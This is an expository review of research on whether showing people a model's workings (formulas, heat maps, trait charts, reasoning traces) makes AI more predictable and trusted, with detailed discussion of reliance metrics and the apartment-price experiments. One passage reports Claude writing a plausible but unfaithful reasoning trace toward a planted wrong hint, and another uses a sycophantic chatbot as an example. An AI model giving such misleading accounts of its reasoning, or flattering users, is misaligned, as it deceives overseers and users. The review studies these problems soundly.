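# Whether showing people a model's workings makes AI more predictable and more trusted

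## What is shown to people and what it is meant to achieve

An interpretability display is anything that developers or researchers show a person about how an AI model works or why it gave a particular output, such as a formula, a chart, a passage with some words highlighted, or the model's own written reasoning. Builders of expert systems, programs that reasoned from hand-written rules, were already adding explanations in the 1980s (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018, *Metrics for Explainable AI*). Much of this work aims to help people predict what the model will do and to increase their trust in it.

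*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) describes an interface that shows people a chart of a chatbot's predicted character after they write its instructions and before they exchange any messages with it. The interface was built because an instruction as innocent as "be supportive" might produce a chatbot that never challenges a harmful idea. For example, a person who wants emotional support might instruct a chatbot to be warm, be supportive and take the user's side, then see that one of the longest wedges on the chart is labeled "sycophantic", meaning that the chatbot is predicted to flatter its users and agree with whatever they say. She can use the chatbot anyway, rewrite her instructions, or dismiss the chart as nonsense. Which choice is wise depends on things she cannot check herself: whether the wedge corresponds to anything the chatbot will do, whether she understands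 the label as the designers do, and how a "sycophantic" chatbot would answer a user who announces that he is quitting his job tomorrow.

### Four kinds of display

Some models are small enough to print in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues used a formula that estimates the price of a flat in one New York neighbourhood. Its shorter version has two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and adds $350,000 to the estimate for each bathroom, so people can calculate its output by hand.

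Most models are far too large for that, so researchers often explain one output at a time, after the fact. A heat map might colour the words in a hotel review that counted most towards the verdict "deceptive", or the screen might show similar reviews beside it. These explanations are often approximations. One common technique fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around a single case, then shows people the simple model.

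A display can also be based on a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between input and output. Some patterns in these numbers, called internal features, correspond to a concept or a trait. For example, the interface calculates the chatbot chart before any conversation starts, using the activations that the written instructions produce.

Many language models write a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text in plain English, before they answer, and developers can let users read it. Anthropic did this with its model Claude and named trust as one benefit, because watching Claude's reasoning "makes it easier to understand and check its answers".

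That pairing of openness with trust is very common. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. In 108 of them the principle was transparency and explainability, while the next most frequent principles had 23 papers each. Many of the 108 assumed that transparency builds trust. Duenser and Douglas also report an opposing argument, that someone who can inspect a process is less uncertain about it and so has less need to trust anybody.

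### Predictability, trust and reliance

Predictability here means how well a particular person can foresee what a particular model will output for a given input. A model can become more predictable without becoming more accurate. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a model that answers a yes-or-no question correctly half the time, no better than a coin flip. Suppose an explanation then shows that the model does well on some groups of loan applicants and badly on others. Its accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer who has seen the explanation knows when to rely on its answers.

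Stated trust is an attitude, which researchers measure by asking people about it. Most of this literature borrows its definition from John Lee and Katrina See (2004), who described trust in automation as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is behaviour, meaning whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the model's advice. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) criticise the field for confusing the two. They cite a study of hotel reviews that defined "trust" as the share of cases in which people went along with the model, and a study of university admissions that used the same word for answers to a questionnaire, so the two "trust" results measure different things.

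Reliance can also be good or bad, depending on the case. People overrely when they accept wrong advice and underrely when they reject right advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call reliance appropriate only when people can tell the model's right outputs from its wrong ones and act on the difference. By that standard, someone who always follows a highly accurate system is merely complying, even if the results are good.

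Jacovi and Miller call what a model is trusted to do a contract. The contract for a support chatbot might be that it will tell a user when his plan is dangerous. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is able to keep it, and a person's trust is deserved, or "warranted", if the model's trustworthiness causes it. To test this, we can imagine damaging the model's ability to keep the contract and ask whether the person's trust would fall. It would not fall if an attractive interface had won the person over. Someone can therefore trust a good model for a bad reason, in which case it is only by luck that nothing goes wrong for her.

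These four things can move separately, and it is not hard to find cases.

- The trait chart may let the chatbot's designer foresee flattery that she had not expected. Predictability goes up and her trust goes down, which is exactly what should happen if the chart is right.
- A redesign with smoother graphics may raise trust while everybody predicts the model as badly as before.
- An employee whose firm requires a tool relies on it every day and may trust it very little. People do also accept advice voluntarily while holding reservations about the system that gives it, according to earlier work that *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites. In the opposite case, a driver may say that he trusts the navigation system and take his own route because he trusts himself more.
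- If flat prices crash while the price formula stays as it was, its user can still compute every output, still believes in it and still follows it. Her trust has simply stopped being deserved.

The last case is the nastiest, since neither a questionnaire nor a record of her decisions would register any change.

Some philosophers would not use the word "trust" here. They argue that we can only rely on objects, because objects are unaware of our vulnerability and cannot betray us. Jacovi and Miller keep the word for systems to which people attribute intentions, which surely include emotional-support chatbots. Duenser and Douglas add that people also trust or distrust the machine's supplier in the ordinary sense.

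### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing the two. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of that forecast. If the explanation sounds right but doesn't describe what the program did, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation, because she now believes she has examined how the program reached its forecast. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines plausibility more bluntly as the power to convince people of the model's output whether or not the model was correct.

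The price formula is the model itself, but any other display might misrepresent how the model works. Reasoning traces are the hardest case because language models are good at writing fluent explanations. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way developers train these models favours explanations that sound good over explanations that are true of the model. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a difficult maths problem and a wrong hint. Claude wrote out convincing steps that led to the hinted answer, but when the researchers traced the activity inside the network, they found that it had not done that calculation.

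Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot tell whether an explanation matches a model's workings by looking at it carefully. Anyone who could would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so human judgements of explanations measure plausibility. They argue that an explanation can also help people make better decisions without being accurate. In their invented example, a system highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing, so they follow the model when it is right and make better decisions, even though every explanation is false.

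Perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, however, because any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a display is for a particular model and particular inputs.

### The chain from display to action

Hoffman and colleagues hypothesised that good and satisfying explanations give users a good mental model, meaning an understanding of how the system works, and that this mental model then produces appropriate trust and better performance. DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a slightly different order in its explainable AI programme. In that version, which *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes, explanations improve both the mental model and performance, and appropriate trust follows from these. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) proposed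 a more general model. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) reduces that model to three steps, in which information leads to understanding and understanding serves whatever goal the person has.

In all three versions, the benefit depends on the user's understanding. But Hoffman and colleagues define a satisfying explanation by whether users feel that they understand, and a plausible but false explanation can give them that feeling. Faithfulness should therefore be a separate first link, and "understanding" is easier to examine as two links, reading the display and predicting the model. This makes five links in total, and a failure at each would produce different evidence.

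1. The display is faithful. If it is not, the person learns a false account of the model, and the more diligently she learns it the more her predictions will follow the display and miss the model. A quiz on the display would still record a success.

2. The person reads it correctly. The chatbot chart attaches a percentage to each trait, and it is tempting to take 60% sycophantic to mean that six replies in ten will flatter. In fact the figure is a position on a scale, and the designers set the top of that scale with instructions written to bring out the trait as strongly as possible. After a misreading, a faithful display yields predictions no better than guesses, perhaps worse. Anthropic makes the same division for reasoning traces, which in a perfect world would be both understandable to the reader and faithful, and it concedes that neither is certain.

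3. She predicts the model better. A display can be true and clear and still have little bearing on the case at hand. The designer may know perfectly well that her chatbot leans towards flattery and have no idea what it will say to the man who is quitting his job. Here she would pass the quiz on the display and forecast the model's outputs no better than someone who never saw it.

4. She trusts the model in proportion to its accuracy. This does not follow from predicting it. With the price formula in hand, anyone can work out that a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms will come out $700,000 dearer than the same flat with one bathroom. To find that absurd, one has to know something about flats. Jacovi and Miller make a similar point about small decision trees, models that a person can follow from top to bottom: on a task for experts, a layperson has no view of what good reasoning would look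 like, so seeing the reasoning gives her no grounds for trust. The sign of a break at this link is accurate prediction combined with trust that rises as much for a bad model as for a good one.

5. She acts on that trust. Scharowski and colleagues list workload, self-confidence and the risks of the task among the other things that govern reliance. If these outweigh her opinion of the model, her answers on the questionnaire improve and her decisions stay as they were. The designer agrees that her chatbot is a flatterer and releases it anyway, because the launch is on Monday.

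Better decisions do not show that the intermediate steps worked. The invented system that highlights random words and commas fails at the first step but still improves decisions, and would continue to do so only as long as nice-looking highlights happened to accompany correct outputs.

Trust in a model can also be deserved without any display of its workings. Jacovi and Miller call this extrinsic trust and compare it to confidence in a doctor who has a long history of correct diagnoses, whatever she says about her methods. For a model, the equivalent is a record of performance on cases like those it will be used on. A display therefore has to offer something that a track record does not. For the support chatbot, the obvious alternative to the chart is half an hour of test conversation. Karny and colleagues point out, however, that some bad behaviour appears only in particular conversations,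 and users may discover it only after the chatbot is in use.

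## How experiments measure predictability, trust and reliance

Researchers can test whether a display makes a model more predictable by asking people to predict the model's output. In a forward simulation, a person sees a new input, such as the floor area and number of bathrooms of a flat, and says what the model will output. The right answer is the model's actual output, even if it is wrong. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, distinguish this skill from making good decisions with the model's help. They cite Carton and colleagues, who concluded that explanations based on input variables did not help people classify things, and Hase and Bansal, who found that some explanations of this type did help people predict the model. These findings can both be true because classifying things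 and predicting the model are different tasks.

In a counterfactual simulation, a person sees a model's answer and an explanation of it, then predicts the model's answer to an altered input. Suppose a model approves a loan, and the explanation is that the applicant's income was high enough. The experimenter then halves the income, or keeps the income and deletes the credit history, and asks the person what the model will decide. A good explanation should help the person predict the new decision as well as understand the original one. The test also suits language models, whose replies vary too much to predict word for word. After reading why a chatbot advised one user against quitting his job, the person only has to predict whether it would give the same advice to a user with a year's savings.

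Either test yields a percentage of correct predictions. The display's contribution is the difference it makes to that percentage:

simulation gain = accuracy in predicting the model with the display − accuracy without it

If people predict 62% of the outputs without the display and 70% with it, the gain is 8 percentage points. Experiments need to subtract the first figure because people can often predict a model without knowing anything about it. Someone who always says "approve" will score 90% on a model that approves nine loans in ten. And if a model is usually right, anyone who knows the subject can predict its answers by working them out themselves. This method fails only when the model is wrong, which is when a loan officer most needs to predict it. A test made up mostly of the model's correct answers may therefore show little gain from even a very good display.

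The measured gain can also be too high. A reasoning trace that ends with "so this application should be approved" reveals the output, so people who read it will score perfectly without learning anything that helps them predict the decision on the next applicant.

Asking people whether they feel able to predict a model is much easier than testing whether they can, but it measures perceived predictability, not actual predictability. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 306 people ten loan applications, along with recommendations from a conventional classifier. Some people saw only the recommendations. Others could also use a dashboard of five explanation tools, or get the same explanations from a chatbot, which either followed a script or ran on the language model GPT-4. Afterwards, people with the dashboard or the scripted chatbot rated the classifier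 as more understandable and predictable than people who saw only the recommendations did.

But participants in that experiment didn't have to predict any of the classifier's outputs. The closest thing to an objective test compared the three input variables that each participant named as most important to their decision with a ranking of the variables by effect on the classifier. People with the GPT-4 chatbot matched the ranking significantly worse than people with the other displays. So we know that some of these displays made the classifier feel more predictable, but not whether anyone could predict it better.

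### Counting trust and reliance

In trust questionnaires, people rate statements about a system, usually on a five- or seven-point scale, and researchers average the ratings. He and colleagues used three sets of statements, about the system's competence, its predictability and the person's general trust in it. Other researchers use different questions to measure what they also call trust. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 user studies and attributes the field's lack of agreement on how to evaluate explanations partly to such competing definitions.

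The simplest measure of behaviour is the agreement rate, the share of a person's final decisions that match the model's. But a competent person will often agree with an accurate model even when ignoring its advice. Most researchers therefore ask people for an answer before showing them the advice, as in 20 of the 22 studies of appropriate reliance that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. They can then calculate the switch rate, which is how often people adopt the model's answer after initially disagreeing with it. Asking for an answer first may affect the result, since people may be less willing to abandon an answer they have just committed to.

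When the answer is a number, people can also move part of the way. The weight of advice records how far they go:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose a buyer values a flat at $800,000, learns that the model says $1,000,000, and settles on $850,000. She has moved a quarter of the way, so the weight is 0.25. Zero means that she ignored the advice, and 1 means that she adopted it outright. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give her a weight of 4.)

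None of these measures distinguishes right advice from wrong, so researchers also count the two separately. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the person's first answer is essential here too. If a doctor ends up missing a cancer after the model missed it, the model may have talked her out of a correct diagnosis, or she may have been going to miss it anyway. They regard these as ethically very different. They therefore set aside every case in which the person and the model agreed from the start, and calculate two shares from the rest:

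- Relative AI reliance: when the person was wrong at first and the model was right, how often did she move to the model's answer?
- Relative self-reliance: when she was right at first and the model was wrong, how often did she keep her own answer?

Even "overreliance" has more than one meaning. Under the older approach that Raees and Papangelis describe, the doctor overrelies even if she had missed the cancer before she saw any advice. The formula in their appendix counts only right answers that people changed to wrong ones, and divides by all initial disagreements. Suppose someone initially disagrees with the model in ten cases, the model is wrong in four of them, and she switches to the model's wrong answer in two. Her overreliance under the appendix formula is 20%, although she accepted half of the wrong advice she had initially disagreed with.

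A display can improve one of Schemmer and colleagues' two shares while damaging the other. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing similar past examples made people better at moving to right advice than explanations based on input variables did. But relative self-reliance was lower with examples than with no explanation, by somewhere between 1.0% and 24.6%. The loan experiment of He and colleagues had a similar result:

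| Measure | No display | Dashboard | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that matched the model | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switches to the model after disagreement | 31% | 57% | 57% |
| Moves from a wrong answer to right advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Right answers kept against wrong advice | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 63% |

Both displays produced statistically significant changes in agreement, switching and self-reliance, but not in correct decisions. Because seven of the ten recommendations were right and every decision was a yes or a no, we can calculate from these averages how often people's final decisions matched the model's right and wrong answers. Without a display, they matched about 76% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. With the dashboard, they matched about 86% and 85%, so people followed the model almost as often when it was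 wrong as when it was right. With the GPT-4 chatbot, they matched about 87% of its right answers and 93% of its wrong ones.

### Discrimination and response bias

A display might lead people to accept more wrong advice either by making them worse at recognising it or by making them more willing to accept any advice. Signal detection theory, which describes how observers distinguish a signal from noise, provides a separate measure of each effect.

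In signal detection theory, each recommendation leaves the user with an impression of how convincing it is. Right recommendations are more convincing on average than wrong ones, but the two groups overlap. The user accepts every recommendation that is more convincing than some threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the spread of impressions within each group. Response bias (c) is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages.

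Let H be the share of right recommendations that she accepts and F the share of wrong ones. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models choose to act, gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 90% becomes 1.28. If d′ is zero, the user accepts wrong advice as often as right advice. The value of c is negative when she leans towards accepting advice and positive when she leans towards rejecting it.

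The formulas assume that both groups of impressions have the same spread. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) instead uses A′, which doesn't require this assumption and runs from 0.5 for no discrimination to 1 for perfect discrimination. Small numbers of cases cause a more practical problem, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. In the loan experiment, each person saw only three wrong recommendations and could easily have accepted all three. The usual remedy is to add half a case to the count and one to the total, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for people trying to tell AI teammates from human ones. Three out of three then becomes 3.5 out of 4, or 87.5%. With so few cases, much of one person's d′ comes from the correction.

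In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. When the model disagreed with them, people adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those pooled rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which means people could barely tell good advice from bad and were reluctant to take either. Four of the datasets also included about 50,000 further decisions by people who saw explanations. Berger and colleagues had thought that explanations might help people tell good advice from bad and make them more willing to take advice, but found no clear pattern for either effect.

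They calculated H and F only from disagreements. If a researcher includes every question, d′ also reflects what people already know. For example, someone who never looks at the advice and gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right, whether or not the model does, will match 70% of the model's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Her d′ will be 1.05.

### How the model's accuracy changes the verdict

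An invented example shows how much a result can depend on the choice of measure. People answer yes-or-no questions with a model's help. Without a display of the model's workings, they accept 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. With the display, they accept 90% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones.

Suppose the model is right on 70 questions out of 100. Without the display, people accept 56 of the 70 right answers and 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so they accept 71 in all. They also decide 71 questions correctly, namely the 56 right answers they accepted and the 15 wrong ones they rejected. With the display they accept 63 right answers and 21 wrong ones. That makes 84 acceptances and 72 correct decisions, because they now reject only nine wrong answers. The same rates give a different result if the model is right only half the time:

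| | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Model right 70% of the time: answers accepted | 71% | 84% |
| Model right 70% of the time: correct decisions | 71% | 72% |
| Model right 50% of the time: answers accepted | 65% | 80% |
| Model right 50% of the time: correct decisions | 65% | 60% |
| Discrimination (d′), both models | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Response bias (c), both models | −0.42 | −0.90 |

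The three studies can reach different conclusions although people responded to right answers, and to wrong answers, in exactly the same way in each. A researcher who treats acceptance as trust can report that the display raised trust by 13 points. One who counts correct decisions can report a small improvement with the better model, but will report harm with the worse one. The signal detection figures describe people's responses best, because they show that people became slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones and much more willing to accept an answer.

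Whether the display appears to help depends on how often the model is right. The display adds 10 points of acceptance on right answers and 20 on wrong ones. If the model is right in a proportion p of cases, the share of correct decisions changes by 10p − 20(1 − p) points, which is zero when p is two-thirds. Above that accuracy the display appears to help, and with a model that is right 90% of the time the gain is 7 points. This calculation assumes that people accept advice at the same rates however accurate the model is. In practice they would probably become warier of a model that they kept catching in errors, but many experiments are short and give them little chance to learn how often the model is wrong.

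Researchers often set the model's accuracy themselves. For example, He and colleagues chose ten loan applications so that the classifier would be right on seven, after a pilot in which people working alone were right about 60% of the time. This design is sensible, but a finding that the display did not change accuracy then applies to a model that is right on 70% of those applications. The same display could have a different effect at a bank whose model is right 95% of the time or has become less accurate.

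*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a real case similar to the invented one. Adding written explanations to a model's advice raised appropriate reliance (following right advice and overriding wrong advice) by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The improvement in appropriate reliance therefore gives little reason to expect a benefit with a less accurate model.

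Researchers also disagree about whether a result like this should count as success. Schemmer and colleagues describe an older view from automation research, that reliance is appropriate if it produces the best joint performance. A user who is right 50% of the time should then always follow a machine that is right 99% of the time. On that view, the display in the invented example makes reliance more appropriate with the 70% model, even though discrimination falls. Schemmer and colleagues accept this reasoning when the machine's errors are random, because nobody could learn to spot them. If the errors follow a pattern, a person who recognises it can do better than either she or the machine would alone, and they want a measure that gives her a higher score for doing so.

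Sometimes people would clearly do better just by accepting more of a model's advice, even without getting better at judging it. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people detected fake hotel reviews 51% of the time, while the model detected them 87% of the time. Studies would probably be most informative if they published how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice, together with the model's accuracy. Readers could then calculate how the display would affect people's accuracy with a better or worse model.

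### When questionnaires and behaviour disagree

*Examining Correlation Between Trust and Transparency with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Kartikeya, 2021) compared a trust questionnaire with a measure of how much a model influenced people's answers. Fifty people read 15 restaurant reviews and guessed how many stars, from one to five, each reviewer had given. After each guess they saw the output of a text classifier, a much simpler system than today's language models, and guessed again. Half of them saw only the classifier's star rating. The others saw its confidence in each possible rating and the words in the review that had influenced it most. Kartikeya counted an answer as influenced if the second guess was closer than the first to the classifier's rating, and excluded cases where the first guess already matched it.

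The display increased that influence from 33% to 60% on reviews that the classifier got right, and from 33% to 56% on those it got wrong by one or two stars. On the three reviews that it got badly wrong, influence rose from 50% to 65%. On the questionnaire's seven-point scale, average trust was lower with the display (4.50) than without it (4.71), but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract still reports a significant increase in trust, because Kartikeya defines trust there as influence.

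The experiment had 25 people in each group, too few to establish that the display left attitudes unchanged. The display also combined highlighted words with confidence figures, so either could have influenced people. But the questionnaire alone would not have revealed the large change in behaviour, which included people being influenced more by badly wrong ratings.

The much larger loan experiment also found a mismatch between people's behavior and their stated trust. Agreement with the classifier rose by 12 points with the dashboard, but ratings of its competence and of general trust did not differ significantly between groups. People who reported more general trust tended to agree with the classifier only slightly more (a correlation of 0.25, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), and they tended to be less likely to keep a right answer against wrong advice (−0.20). Their trust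 had almost no relationship (0.03) with whether they ended up with the right answer after an initial disagreement.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a closer connection between questionnaire answers and behaviour. People's scores on a scale of trust and willingness to believe an AI system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, and accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. Those who used the system's explanations in their decisions tended to score higher, while those who used the underlying evidence tended to score lower. But we can't conclude from a correlation between individuals that a display which changes people's answers will also change what they do. In the experiments by Kartikeya and by He and colleagues, behaviour changed without a matching change in general trust.

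Researchers can measure appropriate reliance only when somebody knows the right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a support chatbot tells a user to keep his job and he does, a researcher can record that he followed the advice but may have no way to classify this as appropriate reliance or overreliance. Predictions are easier to score because the chatbot's designer can say in advance what it will tell the user, and the researcher can compare her prediction with its reply.

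## Showing the full workings of simple models

An interpretability display is most likely to help when the model is a formula short enough to work out by hand. The display is faithful because the formula is the model, and a patient reader can calculate an output before seeing it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested displays of this kind in four experiments with 3,800 online participants, published in final form in 2021. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so we can tell which comparisons they planned and which they added after seeing the data.

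Participants estimated the sale prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side. Everyone could see eight facts about each flat: its number of bedrooms, bathrooms and total rooms, its floor area, maintenance fee and days on the market, and its distances from the subway and a school. Four groups also had the help of a linear regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed number and adds up the results. Each of these groups had a different version of the model, which used either two of the facts or all eight and had its multipliers either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model.

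Both formulas gave the same output, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for all but one of the flats in the main test. On those flats, everyone who had a model got the same advice, so differences in behaviour between those groups came from how the researchers presented the model.

People practised on ten flats, where they saw the model's estimate, gave their own and then learned the sale price. The test had twelve new flats. For each one, people guessed what the model would say, saw what it did say, and then gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated three distances from these answers:

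- Simulation error: from the person's guess of the model's output to the actual output.
- Deviation: from the model's output to the person's own estimate. A small deviation means that she followed the model closely.
- Prediction error: from her own estimate to the real sale price.

### What participants could calculate

The inputs and outputs that the researchers published for the two-variable model fit this formula:

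price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

One of the test flats had two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,240 square feet. The formula gives $700,000 + $1,240,000 − $260,000 = $1,680,000, which participants saw rounded to $1.7 million. The flat had sold for $1.7 million.

The researchers invented the last flat in the test, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,050,000 + $726,000 − $260,000 = $1,516,000. The flat has no true price, but the researchers were confident that $1.5 million was far too much. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues explained in an earlier draft that neither model accounts for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

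Psychologists call this a broken-leg problem. A formula may predict very well whether a man will go to the cinema this week, but we should ignore it if we know that he has just broken his leg. Every participant could see that the flat had only one bedroom. Those who saw the formula could also work out that bathrooms accounted for more than a million dollars of the estimate, so the researchers expected them to be better at catching the mistake.

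### Better predictions, but not better decisions

People who saw the two-variable formula were much better at predicting the model's output than the other three groups with a model. Based on the published test statistics, their average simulation error was about 0.9 standard deviations lower, which is a large effect.

The worst group had also seen a complete and faithful formula, but with eight variables. The gap between these two groups was $129,000, about a tenth of the average sale price. Showing people a full model can make it harder for them to predict. A rough estimate from the test statistics is that, compared with hiding the model, showing the formula reduced simulation error by about $90,000 when it had two variables and increased it by about $40,000 when it had eight.

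Better prediction did not lead people to follow the model more closely. On the ten ordinary flats, the planned comparison between the visible two-variable model and the hidden eight-variable one showed no significant difference in how far people's estimates deviated from the model's. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. People would have benefited from following the model more closely, since their estimates were less accurate than the model's, though more accurate than those of people who had no model. The display hardly affected final accuracy. The largest gap in prediction error between any two groups with a model was about $16,000, roughly 1% of the average price.

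For the flat with three bathrooms, people who could see the workings gave estimates closer to the model's inflated figure. Those shown the two-variable formula estimated $1.48 million on average. The other unusual flat was a real one, with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-variable model predicted $1.19 million. Again, people who saw the workings made larger errors than people who didn't, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

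Stated trust was slightly higher among people with the visible two-variable model, who rated their confidence in its estimates 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-variable model. This small effect (0.23 standard deviations) shrank to 0.07, indistinguishable from zero, when the researchers repeated the experiment on 750 new participants with prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country. The findings on prediction, following the model and the flat with three bathrooms held up in the repeat.

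### Was it too much information?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes for the surprising finding that people who understand a formula are worse at noticing when it goes wrong. The first is information overload, where the numbers on the screen distract people from the flat itself, so they miss its odd layout. The second is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their estimates close to a number they can already see.

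In the original experiment and the repeat, the number people could see was their own guess of the model's output. Those who could calculate the formula had guessed close to $1.5 million. Those with a hidden model guessed lower, apparently because they wrongly assumed it would allow for the strange layout, and the lower guess gave them a better starting point.

In one further experiment, people estimated the prices of all twelve flats before they learned that there would be a model, then revised their estimates after seeing its output. Another experiment used only the two-variable model and no longer asked people to guess its output. Half the participants in that experiment also saw a red warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms and that they should take this into consideration. The table gives the gap between the visible and hidden models on the flat with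 three bathrooms, converted from the test statistics into standard deviations.

| Experiment | Earlier guess in view | How much less people corrected a visible model |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1,250 people) | Guess of the model's output | 0.19 |
| Lower prices (750) | Guess of the model's output | 0.34 |
| Own estimates first (999) | Own estimate of the price | 0.01 |
| No guessing step (800), without warning | None | 0.37 |
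| No guessing step (800), with warning | None | 0.00 |

Anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation, because the harm also appeared in the experiment without the guessing step. The warning removed the harm, as we would expect if people who could see the formula had overlooked the layout. Asking people for their own estimates first also removed it, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each flat, but that design also changed the anchor.

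Still, the case for overload is weaker than it looks. Two multipliers and a constant are not much to take in. If detail were the problem, eight multipliers should do more harm than two, but the number of variables had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistakes. A more helpful anchor may have hidden extra harm in the eight-variable group, since people in that group were so bad at guessing the model's output. The experiment that removed the anchor had no eight-variable model, so it could not test this.

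A rival explanation to overload is that the formula gave people a reason to believe the estimate. Someone may notice the three bathrooms, see that the model adds $350,000 for each, and conclude that the estimate already accounts for them. The warning would also help someone who reasons this way, because it pointed out the layout and told people to take it into consideration. Showing some people an equally busy screen of irrelevant numbers would help to separate the two explanations, because if overload is the cause, those numbers should do the same damage. The researchers recorded only people's answers, not where they looked or what they were thinking, and say that overload is "seemingly" the cause.

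Their suggestions do not depend much on which account is right. They propose warning people about unusual cases, asking people for their own estimates first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them. The harm is modest, and the evidence for it comes from a handful of odd flats, most of them invented, so these experiments give no estimate of how often a visible formula would mislead a real buyer.

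### Understanding an admissions algorithm without trusting it

In a university-admissions experiment, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) found that displaying a larger formula could help people. *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* studied 199 people and an algorithm that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four grades, from strong reject to strong accept. The algorithm was also a linear model, with fifteen input variables.

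Some participants saw a white-box display, a bar chart showing how each variable added to the applicant's total and where the boundaries between grades lay. Others saw only inputs and decisions. Separately, some people could change an applicant's details and see how the decision changed, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. A control group saw only a list of the variables.

Everyone then took a twelve-question quiz on predicting the algorithm's decisions and how changes to an application would affect those decisions. Most people would guess that better grades help an applicant, even if they had learned nothing about the algorithm. Cheng and colleagues therefore hid the names of three variables and asked, for example, what would happen if "Unnamed Attribute 1" rose from 40 to 70.

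| Display | Correct answers out of 12 | Extra minutes | Change in trust, 7-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of variables only | 4.6 | | |
| Fixed applicants, workings hidden | 5.2 | 1.1 | +0.02 |
| Fixed applicants, workings shown | 6.0 | 2.7 | +0.24 |
| Interactive, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.2 | +0.24 |
| Interactive, workings shown | 7.5 | 7.1 | +0.05 |

All the improvements in quiz scores except the smallest were statistically significant. Letting people experiment with the algorithm raised their scores more than showing them its workings did, but it took longer. Some of that advantage may not reflect better understanding. Cheng and colleagues say people spent the extra minutes using the displays to answer the quiz, so a participant with an interactive display could perhaps have entered the altered application and read off the answer.

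The chart did the arithmetic for people, which is probably why fifteen variables helped here when eight did harm in the flats experiment. With the price formula, people had to do eight multiplications and add up the results, and the researchers scored their answers in dollars. In the admissions quiz, people mostly had to give a direction, a ranking or one of four grades. The number of variables may matter less than how much work the display leaves to the reader.

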